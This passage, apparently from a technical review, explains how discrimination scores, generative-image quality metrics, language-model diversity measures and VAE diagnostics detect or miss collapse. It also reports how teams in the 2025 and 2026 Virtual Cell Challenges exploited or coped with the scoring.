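A model that predicts the same response to every perturbation can have a low average error and a high Pearson-delta, but its predictions are useless for telling perturbations apart. A discrimination score measures this by checking whether each prediction is closer to its own target than to the targets of other perturbations.

### Ranking the true outcomes

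Suppose a test set has n perturbations, each with a true effect and a predicted effect, both measured as changes from the control cells.

1. Take the prediction for one perturbation and measure its distance to every true effect in the test set, including the right one.
2. Rank the true effects from nearest to farthest.
3. Record the rank r of the right one.
4. Convert the rank to a score, 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1), so that first place scores 1 and last place scores 0.
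5. Repeat for every perturbation and average the scores.

Random predictions score 0.5 on average, and a constant prediction scores exactly 0.5. Because the constant is the same for every perturbation, its distances to the n true effects are also the same, and step 2 produces the same order every time. Each true effect has one place in that order. Over the whole test, the recorded ranks are therefore 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, each occurring once. Their average is (n + 1)/2, and

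1 − ((n + 1)/2 − 1)/(n − 1) = 1/2.

With three perturbations, for instance, the constant scores 1 for the true effect nearest to it, 0.5 for the next and 0 for the farthest. The proof works for any constant and any distance, so nobody can find a better constant by searching, as Zheng and colleagues did with AI judges. (If two true effects are equally far from the prediction, they should share the average of their ranks.)

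A model could still trivially beat 0.5 by adjusting only the perturbed gene, as the improved baseline of Wong and colleagues does. If evaluators exclude that gene from the distances, the proof holds only approximately, because the distances for each perturbation are then computed over a slightly different set of genes.

The effects in this comparison are averages over many cells. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) argues against scoring single cells, because cells with different perturbations often look alike. A single-cell score would depend on this overlap as much as on the model's quality.

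### Ranking the predictions

Wu and colleagues introduced rank metrics for perturbation models in *PerturBench*. Biologists often use such models to choose a few promising perturbations to test in the laboratory, so the models need to rank them correctly. For each perturbation, the metric computes the share of predictions for other perturbations that are at least as close to the true effect as the prediction for that perturbation. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions score 0.5.

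With this version, a constant's score depends entirely on how ties are counted, because all its predictions are equally far from any true effect. Under the "at least as close" rule, every tie counts against the model, so an exact constant scores 1, the worst possible result. It would score a perfect 0 if only strictly closer predictions counted, and 0.5 if each tie counted as half.

In practice, tiny numerical differences can break the ties. This may have happened to the baseline that received the cell type but not the drug, which scored 0.47 and 0.50 on two rank metrics. Most of the models that received the drug scored between 0.09 and 0.17. A simple linear model had a larger average error than the drug-blind baseline but scored 0.27 and 0.28 on the rank metrics, so it had learned something about the drugs that its error didn't show.

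The rank metrics also revealed an unintended collapse in a generative model called SAMS-VAE. On data from melanoma cells, its average error was 0.026, compared with 0.025 for a simplified version. On the corresponding rank metric, SAMS-VAE scored 0.46 and the simplified version 0.22. Wu and colleagues found that SAMS-VAE internally represented all the perturbations by nearly identical lists of numbers.

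### Why exaggeration raises the score

A discrimination score also depends on the distance measure. A common choice is the absolute-value distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true effects over all genes. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can improve its score under this distance by exaggerating all its predictions.

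Let pⱼ be the predicted change of gene j and tⱼ the true change, and multiply every prediction by a large number k. Once k|pⱼ| is larger than |tⱼ|, the difference for one gene is

|k·pⱼ − tⱼ| = k|pⱼ| − sign(pⱼ)·tⱼ,

and the sum over all genes is

distance = k·Σ|pⱼ| − Σ sign(pⱼ)·tⱼ.

The first sum is the same for every true effect, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second sum adds the size of each gene's true change if the model predicted the direction correctly and subtracts it if not. For very large predictions, the ranking therefore depends only on whether the predicted and true signs agree, with more weight on genes that change a lot.

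Suppose one perturbation changes two genes by (4, −4) and a weaker one changes them by (0.5, 0.5). The table compares three predictions for the first perturbation.

| Prediction | Distance to the right effect | Distance to the other effect | Average error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| (4, −4) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| (100, −100) | 192 | 200 | 96 |

The cautious prediction has the right direction but is closer to the wrong effect than to the right one. Multiplying it by 100 makes the right effect the closest, but raises the average error from 3 to 96.

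Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so exaggeration doesn't change it. All three predictions have a cosine of 1 with the right effect and 0 with the other, so all three pass.

The choice of distance measure matters just as much with real data. Liu and colleagues took the measured effects of 115 perturbations in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, and used them as predictions for the same perturbations in embryonic stem cells. These predictions scored only slightly above 0.5 with the absolute-value or Euclidean distance, but nearly 0.8 with cosine similarity.

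Giving each prediction the same overall size as the true effect did not help, and the scores stayed close to 0.5. The reason is that perturbations with weak effects are fairly close to everything. Suppose one perturbation in the test set has no effect at all. If the prediction has length L and the right effect has length T, the Euclidean distance ranks the right effect ahead of the empty one only when

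cosine > T / (2L).

If the lengths are equal, the cosine must exceed 0.5, which is hard to reach when the prediction comes from another type of cell. A cosine of 0.05 is enough if the prediction is ten times too long.

Liu and colleagues suggest using either cosine similarity or predictions scaled to the right size. Cosine similarity ignores the size of an effect, which they defend because measured size depends on technical factors such as how well the CRISPR guides work and how researchers process the data. They also acknowledge that the cosine version may be easy to do well on, since a prediction only needs to resemble its own target more than the other targets. A model whose predictions have a cosine of 0.1 with the right effect and 0.05 with all the others gets a perfect score.

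The cosine version detects a constant output as well as any other version. *STRAND* (2026), which introduces a perturbation model, includes it as a check for mode collapse.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a discrimination score as a central metric in a public competition in 2025. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the task as predicting how human embryonic stem cells respond when CRISPR lowers the activity of a gene. Teams received the measured responses for some genes and had to predict them for others. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

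Three metrics decided the ranking. The baseline values in the table come from a participant, lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*.

| Metric | What it measures | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score | Whether a prediction is closest to its own true effect, by absolute-value distance | 0.514 |
| Differential expression score | The share of the truly changed genes that the prediction also lists as changed | 0.106 |
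| Mean absolute error | The average error over all genes | 0.027 |

The mean baseline's discrimination score was close to 0.5, as the proof requires, but slightly above it. Part of the excess probably comes from the scoring software. According to the documentation for Arc Institute's *cell_eval2*, the successor to the scoring tool used in 2025, the older tool divided ranks by n instead of n − 1. With the 50 perturbations of the public leaderboard, that alone would raise a constant output's score from 0.5 to 0.51.

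The organisers used the skill formula to rescale each metric so that the mean baseline scored 0 and a perfect prediction scored 1, then averaged the three results. But they counted any result below 0 as 0, as another participant explains (LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*).

Almost all the models had a larger absolute error than the mean baseline. Negative scores on this metric did not count, so teams could exaggerate their predictions without penalty to improve their discrimination scores. The winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and according to LaPierre, this was the lowest error among the top ten. A 37-fold error gives a skill of 1 − 37 = −36, so even with perfect scores on the other two metrics, the winner would have averaged about −11 if negative scores had counted. LaPierre reports that without the floor on this metric, the top 50 entries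 would all have had negative totals.

The rescaling gave extra weight to improvements in discrimination. Raising the raw discrimination score by 0.1 added 0.1/(1 − 0.514) = 0.21 to the rescaled score, while the same increase in the raw differential expression score added only 0.11. Arc Institute reports that the second-placed team designed its approach around this difference.

Liu and colleagues also entered the competition and came third. They combined measured responses from other cell lines, then multiplied their predictions by a factor tuned on the training data. They argue that the benefit of scaling follows from the geometry and isn't a hack, and the organisers agree that it isn't exactly a bug. Scaling alone isn't enough, because a constant multiplied by any number is still a constant and scores 0.5. But after scaling, the submitted predictions no longer described a cell realistically.

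### How a constant passed another metric

In the autumn, participants found that they could multiply their total scores by transforming their data, for example with logarithms. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that even random data, once transformed, sometimes scored better than the top models. Random predictions can't consistently beat chance on discrimination, so much of the gain probably came from the differential expression score.

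Chu's *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* explains a serious weakness in that score. Teams submitted their own control cells along with their predictions, and the software found changed genes by comparing the two. Some teams submitted ordinary counts for the controls and logarithms for the perturbed cells, which made nearly every gene look changed. The organisers then blocked submissions with this mismatch.

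Chu found a way around this by submitting the average profile of the real control cells as the prediction for every perturbation, along with controls whose activity was close to zero. The most active genes then appeared to have changed the most. In the real data, the test most often identifies the most active genes as changed, so the predicted and real lists overlapped. The software also cut the predicted list to the number of genes that had truly changed.

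On the training data, this constant had a differential expression score of 0.32, three times the mean baseline's score on the leaderboard. LaPierre's technical duplicate, which used half the real cells to predict the other half, scored only about 0.39. The constant came this close to a real experiment mostly because the metric was so noisy. Many of the genes counted as changed were barely active, so a few stray readings were enough to change their rank.

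Chu's constant had a discrimination score of 0.52, which is practically chance. Its total was still about 10 out of 100, because the only penalty for failing to discriminate was a zero for that component.

Chu's team also raised its discrimination score without using the identity of the perturbed gene. The organisers had published the number of cells for each perturbation and the typical number of RNA molecules counted per cell. Both are related to how strongly a perturbation affects cells. For each perturbation, the team copied the cells of the training perturbation with the most similar numbers, which gave a discrimination score of 0.56 on the leaderboard. Chu attributes the gain mainly to recognising the perturbations that have no effect. A model can therefore beat chance on discrimination by using a hint about the size of the effect.

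### Adding more metrics

Late in the competition, the organisers added a $100,000 Generalist Prize based on seven metrics: the original three, Pearson-delta, and three measures of whether a model ranks genes or perturbations correctly. They took the 50 highest-scoring entries from the main competition, ranked them on each metric, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. The winning team was from Altos Labs and included several of the people behind *PerturBench*.

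This prize made absolute error count again, but it ranked entries only against each other, not against the mean baseline. One entry would rank first on error even if all 50 had a larger error than the baseline, as LaPierre's calculation implies they did.

The drug-discovery company Turbine, which came 15th with a regression model, considers the original metrics a reasonable first attempt. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) argues that the right metric depends on how the predictions will be used, and that the competition had no single intended application. In a statement quoted by lcmchris, the organisers justify the floor on the grounds that a model may do badly on one metric and still be better than others on the rest.

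But the floor removed the only strong check on exaggeration. A discrimination score measures whether predictions differ from each other in the right way, and it can be perfect even when every number is wrong. It therefore has to be paired with an error metric, and a result worse than the baseline on that metric has to lower the total. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they chose their models' settings by minimising the average error plus a tenth of the rank score.

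### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2026

The second competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced that teams would have to predict responses in six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. Teams would receive no training set, only the unperturbed cells and a list of genes for each line, but they could train on any other data.

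The organisers also replaced the scoring system with six metrics. One is a discrimination score based on cosine similarity, so exaggeration no longer improves it. Another measures the size of the error, with a correction for noise. The other four concern individual genes:

- whether the predicted directions of change are right
- how far down the list of genes the directions stay right
- how well the predicted set of changed genes matches the real one
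- how accurate the predicted sizes of the changes are

On each metric, the mean baseline scores 0 and a replicate of the real experiment scores 1. Using a replicate as the upper reference fixes a problem from 2025, when even real cells could not score 1 on differential expression.

The results came out in November 2026. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, scored 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira scored 0.3263. If the total is a plain average of the six metrics, the winner got 44% of the way from the mean baseline to a repeated experiment.

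The top five teams all started from measured responses to perturbing the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them to the new cell line. They could do this because 277 of the 300 test genes already had public measurements in K562 cells, and 298 had them in two other lines. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation data covering more than 200 cell lines. FlowState combined 222 public datasets and used no pretrained model. Xaira used a large pretrained model, but combined its output with measured responses and corrected the result statistically.

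Differences between the teams below first place are too small to mean much. Only 0.0198 points separated second place from seventh. The organisers found that changing how single cells are generated from the same average prediction could shift a score by 0.004, more than the gap between third and fourth place.

The ten best models on the leaderboard probably also make too little use of the cell line. In the organisers' analysis, their predictions of the response to one gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Noise makes measurements look less alike, so it may account for part of this gap. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said at the award ceremony that current models add little to what one can learn from real measurements in another cell line.

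A discrimination score that compares perturbations can't detect a model that ignores the cell line. Such a model could copy the response to each gene's perturbation from K562 cells into every new cell line, and its predictions for different genes would still be distinct. Detecting this requires a different ranking, which compares the prediction for a gene in one cell line with the measured responses to perturbing that gene in all the lines. A model that ignored the cell line would then score exactly 0.5, by the same proof as before. In general, the proof applies only to models that ignore the input that differs between the ranked cases.

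Illumina's winning model also predicted far too many changes. In the real experiments, a perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, while the median for Illumina's predictions on the leaderboard data was about 500. Xaira's median was between 122 and 136. The Jaccard index, which the competition uses to compare sets of changed genes, divides the number of genes in both sets by the number in either. With 500 predicted genes and 44 real ones, it can't exceed 44/500, or 0.09. If the final predictions were similar, Illumina must have done well enough on the other metrics to make up for a low Jaccard score. The new scoring is harder to exploit with the tricks used in 2025, but a good total can still hide a large error of one kind, so the six results need to be published separately.

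## How is mode collapse detected when each sample looks good?

A discrimination score checks whether outputs for different inputs differ in the right way. An image generator that draws the same dog for every dog request and the same bird for every bird request would pass, even though it has mode collapse. Mode collapse can't be seen in any single picture, because each one may look perfect.

### How a generator settles on a few outputs

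Mode collapse is a problem of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two competing networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. D learns to tell real images from generated ones, while G learns to raise D's estimate for its own images.

Suppose D stays fixed for a while and G is trained to maximise the average of log D(G(z)). If D scores some image x* highest, G does best by producing x* for every z. Varying the images doesn't raise the average, because D scores each image separately. D will eventually learn to reject x*, but G can then switch to another image, and this can continue without G ever producing the full range of images at once.

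A small discriminator may not force the generator to change what it produces. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) describes an earlier theoretical result that, against a discriminator of size n, a generator with only about n log n / ε² different images can come within ε of the best possible training score.

A conditional generator G(z, c) can also learn to ignore its noise z. Developers often have only one real output for each condition c, and they may train the generator partly on its squared error against that output. Any variation from the noise adds its variance to the expected error, so this term trains the generator to return the average output for each condition. A discriminator penalises blurry averages, but the generator may avoid this penalty by producing one sharp image per condition.

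### What the usual quality scores miss

To compute the Inception Score, an evaluator gives each generated image x to a classifier, which returns a probability p(y|x) for each label y. Let p(y) be the average of these probabilities over all the generated images. Then

Inception Score = exp(average over x of Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|x)/p(y)]).

As shown earlier, a generator can get the maximum score while ignoring the requested class. It can also get the maximum score by producing only one flawless image per class. If it produces ten classes equally often, each image contributes ln 10 and the score is 10, whether the generator produces ten different images or a million.

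The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with real ones. A network turns every image into a list of features, 2,048 in the standard version. The evaluator then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features for the real (r) and generated (g) images:

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the score reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. In the earlier example of body heights, where children and adults were requested equally often, the mean was 155 cm and the standard deviation was 17 cm.

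| Generator | Distance |
|---|---|
| Always returns 155 | 289 |
| Returns 140 for every child and 170 for every adult | 4 |
| Returns 138 or 172 at random | 0 |
| Ignores the request and draws a random person | 0 |

The distance detects the constant, but it barely changes when all variety within each group is lost, because most of the variance lies between the groups. It also gives a perfect score to a generator with only two outputs, since it compares only means and covariances. Matching the full covariance of 2,048 features takes at least 2,049 different images, so real cases are less extreme, but the weakness is the same.

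### Separating quality from variety

Several measures score quality and variety separately. One family treats images as points in feature space and draws a ball around each image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour of the same kind, real or generated.

- Precision is the share of generated images that lie in at least one real ball.
- Recall is the share of real images that lie in at least one generated ball.
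- Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated image, divided by k.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

Precision and density measure quality, while recall and coverage measure variety. Suppose ten real images lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line and k is 1, so the ball around each real image has a radius of 1. A collapsed generator produces 100 images, all at position 3. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Its coverage is 30% because only the balls around 2, 3 and 4 contain a generated image.

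If a failed image at position 40 replaces one of the 100 generated images, its nearest generated neighbor is at 3, so its ball has a radius of 37 and contains eight of the real images. Recall rises to 80%, although the generator has become slightly worse. Coverage stays at 30% because it uses only the balls around real images.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different samples. It starts from a table of similarities between n samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of this table after dividing every entry by n. Then

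Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the samples are identical and n, the number of samples, if they are all completely different. A set containing twenty copies each of five unrelated images scores 5.

To check whether a conditional generator uses its noise, one can fix the condition, draw m samples and compute their average pairwise distance:

2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ distance(G(zᵢ, c), G(zⱼ, c)), summed over all pairs i < j.

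A generator that ignores z scores exactly 0. With squared distances, this average is an estimate of twice the variance within a condition.

The Vendi score and the pairwise distance don't require real images, which is convenient but means that any kind of variation raises them. Pictures of random static would score very well on both. Computing the same number for real images gives a target, and a generator's score can be too high or too low.

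### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang's test estimates how many different images a generator can produce. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for a better than even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator produces N images with equal probability, the chance of at least one duplicate among s samples is about

1 − exp(−s²/(2N)).

Setting this to one half gives N = s²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72s². For 23 people, the formula gives 382 days, close to the true 365. Arora and Zhang use s² as a rough estimate.

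1. Generate s images.
2. Have a program find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples, and find the s at which about half the samples contain a duplicate.

They applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For two of the three GANs, a sample of about 400 generated faces was enough to find duplicates, which suggests that each can produce at most about 160,000 different faces. The third needed about 1,000, which suggests a limit of about a million. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators had not just memorised the data.

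Arora and Zhang also used the test on a Stacked GAN, then the best generator for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Its Inception Score was excellent, at 8.59 out of a possible 10. For cars and for frogs, a batch of 50 samples contained duplicates about half the time, which suggests the generator could make only around 2,500 different images of each, compared with 6,000 of each in the dataset.

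*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a survey, notes that the birthday calculation assumes that all images are equally likely. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself, a sample of 20 will contain a duplicate 61% of the time, even though the generator can produce unlimited different images. Arora and Zhang argue that such concentration is itself a failure. The test is therefore better at measuring effective variety than at counting how many different images a generator can produce.

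The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. CelebA shows about 11,000 people, so 400 of its real photographs would contain around seven pairs of different photographs of the same person. An inspector who counted those as duplicates would find collapse in the real data. Blurry images are also a problem. Arora and Zhang could not get a clear result for variational autoencoders, an older type of generator, because the generated faces lacked detail.

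### When the last checkpoint is the wrong one

A collapsed generator can look better on a standard score, as Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues show in *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (October 2026). They trained a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to generate images from masks showing where microtubules, the thin filaments inside cells, should appear. Biologists need such pairs of masks and images to train segmenters, programs that trace filaments in real recordings.

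The researchers measured realism by how similar the generated images were to their ten nearest real images, and variety by how similar the generated images were to each other. They compared the model version their method selected with the last one saved in the same training run. The bottom row gives the accuracy of a segmenter trained on each set of images and tested on real ones.

| | Real images | Selected version | Last version |
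|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to nearest real images | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Similarity to each other | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | – | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Segmenter accuracy | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The last version had the best Fréchet distance, computed here with features from a newer network, but a segmenter trained on its images performed much worse. Koddenbrock and colleagues describe realism as still improving while variety collapsed, though their realism scores were nearly flat. Even an early version that produced only blurs, with no valid filaments, scored 0.98 for realism.

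They attribute the collapse to how strongly the mask constrains the output. The mask already fixes the position of every filament, so the model can reuse one safe texture and colour without disturbing the structure. The loss of variety may not explain the whole drop in the segmenter's accuracy, because the last version's filaments also had less accurate colours.

Experts could not tell the selected version's images from real ones, choosing correctly in 56 of 110 trials. This is good evidence of realism, but each trial showed only one generated image, so the experiment couldn't have detected collapse.

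### Repetition within one language model

Language models have a similar problem with open-ended requests. A model may give nearly the same answer every time someone asks it for a joke. Different models may also give the same answer, so a user who tries a second chatbot may not get a different joke.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures the first kind with 1,100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle. It samples ten answers from each model and uses a trained classifier to group those that are equivalent in practice. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. The classifier agreed with human judgments on 79% of test pairs.

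They also computed a utility score for an imaginary user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p = 0.8:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0).

Quality is scored from 1 to 10. A model that gave the same flawless answer ten times would have a utility of 0.224 × 10 = 2.24, because only the first answer would count. This constant baseline helps in interpreting the results.

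| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One flawless answer, repeated | 1 | 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher than a model that always gives the same flawless answer would. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, gave the most varied answers, but they were so poor that its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. These models are now old.

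### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied both kinds of repetition in more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

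These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two distinct answers to the same prompt normally are. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the original answers to find a better baseline. Pairs of answers that addressed the same prompt with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two answers can therefore have a high similarity mainly because both are about time.

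Some of the effect remains after this correction. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share for pairs expressing different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In the original answers, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than that description suggested.

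Schaeffer and colleagues noted that nobody had compared the models with people, who also often call time a river. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using 23 open models, 13 languages and 390 prompts that several people had answered. Average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

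The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since one person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. That gap is 0.093, but the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting all answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's answers and different people's, but this check wasn't reported for the comparison between models.

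One-word answers avoid the problems of length and embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name a member of each of 95 categories and to pick any word. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words.

In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. Giving each model a single vote removes the effect of a model repeating itself. In the 14 categories where Parikh could do this, the top answer still got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's. So the models resemble each other more than these people did, although the people were American students from around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could.

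### Does preference training cause the collapse?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame a bias in the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They argue that people prefer familiar text, even when an unusual answer is just as good. They write the reward for an answer as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability),

where the base probability is how likely the model was to give that answer before this training. If the usual penalty for moving away from the base model has strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

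(base probability)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose the base model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. When many answers are equally good, a slight preference for familiar ones therefore makes the model give nearly the same answer every time.

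To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This supports the idea, but the more probable of two equally correct answers may simply be more clearly written. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so they don't give a value for γ directly.

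Much of the collapse happens before preference training. Parikh tested successive versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. The share of its answers that matched the other models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% after it was trained on example answers, then rose only to 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the training data matter too. It compared two versions of a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B. One learned from examples written by two other models, and lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage and 4% in preference training. The other learned from a broader mix, and lost 38% and then 23% at the same two stages. Preference bias may still contribute to the earlier loss, because many of the examples came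 from models that had probably been through preference training.

### Asking for variety

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy, asking for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this raised an embedding-based measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters also found the answers more varied, but for jokes, much of the gain came from just asking for five answers. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated variety at 1.83 for single jokes, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as just asking for many answers, or slightly worse.

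More variety in embeddings doesn't always mean more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one embedding measure of variety within a model rose by 66%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers, so the prompt had mostly replaced one common answer with two others.

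### How much variety is right?

If a question has one correct answer, a model should give that answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 samples and once among only the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. On short programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there came from having fewer wrong answers.

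*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give less varied answers in formats meant for software than in ordinary prose. This is harmful when a program simulates a survey, but not when it extracts a date from a document.

Collapse is much easier to identify when a prompt has a known correct distribution. For example, a model that simulates a fair coin should say "heads" half the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that on prompts that called for an equal chance of each option, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models have the opposite fault on some datasets, producing more varied output than the data they should imitate.

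A diversity score can't distinguish gibberish from useful variety. Davey and colleagues compared 253 pairs of models, and only eight pairs gave answers that were less alike than those of different people. All eight included one of two very small models, whose answers outside English often broke down into gibberish.

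## How is posterior collapse detected in latent-variable models?

A generative model can produce varied, realistic outputs while ignoring the latent code that should determine them. This failure, called posterior collapse, is best known in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress data into a code and rebuild the data from it.

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder receives a data point x, such as a sentence, and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of a code z. Each dimension of z is a random draw from the normal distribution with that dimension's mean and standard deviation. The decoder receives z and returns a probability for every possible x. To generate new data, one draws z from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

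Training maximises

average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs x well from its code. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for x and p(z) is the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much they differ and is zero only if they are identical. The total can't exceed the log probability of the data under the model, so researchers also use it to score how well the model fits.

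In a fully collapsed VAE, the encoder returns the prior for every x. The KL penalty is then zero, and the code carries no information about x.

### Decoders that don't need the code

Many text decoders predict each word from both the code and the correct preceding words. A good enough decoder of this kind can match the true distribution of sentences without the code. The total score is then the highest possible, so any improvement in reconstruction from using the code would be offset by an equal or larger KL penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that many combinations of encoder and decoder reach this maximum, including the collapsed one.

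Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, met this problem when they built a VAE for sentences. With ordinary training, the KL penalty almost always fell to zero, and the VAE scored about the same as a language model without a code. To prevent this, they tried starting training without the KL penalty and introducing it gradually. They also tried hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder, which makes the code more useful.

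The table shows their test errors (negative log probabilities, so lower is better). The VAE's error is the sum of its reconstruction error and its KL penalty.

| Decoder | Language model without a code | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the preceding words | 100 | 99 + 2 = 101 |
| Receives no preceding words | 135 | 110 + 15 = 125 |

When the decoder had the preceding words, the code saved 1 unit of reconstruction error and cost 2. Without them, it saved 25 and cost 15. (The VAE's total is an upper limit on its true error, so the comparison slightly favours the language model.)

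### A slow encoder

A strong decoder makes collapse possible, but the course of training also matters. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) followed a small VAE with a one-dimensional code through training. At first, the code and the data were almost unrelated. The decoder then began to associate different codes with different data, but the encoder did not keep up and still returned nearly the same distribution for every input. The training objective penalises this mismatch, which the decoder can reduce by ignoring the code again.

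To test this explanation, He and colleagues updated the encoder many times before each update of the decoder, usually for no more than the first five passes through the data. On Yahoo texts, the ordinary VAE collapsed completely and had an error of 329.0. With the extra updates, the KL divergence was 5.6 and the error was 328.2. The objective and the networks were the same, so this is good evidence that a slow encoder contributes to collapse. But the errors differ by only 0.2%, and a language model without a code had a lower error than either, at 328.0.

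Reducing the KL penalty to a fifth of its normal weight raised both the KL divergence, to 19.1, and the error, to 332.2. A model that encodes more information in its latent code can therefore fit the data worse.

### Too much noise in the decoder

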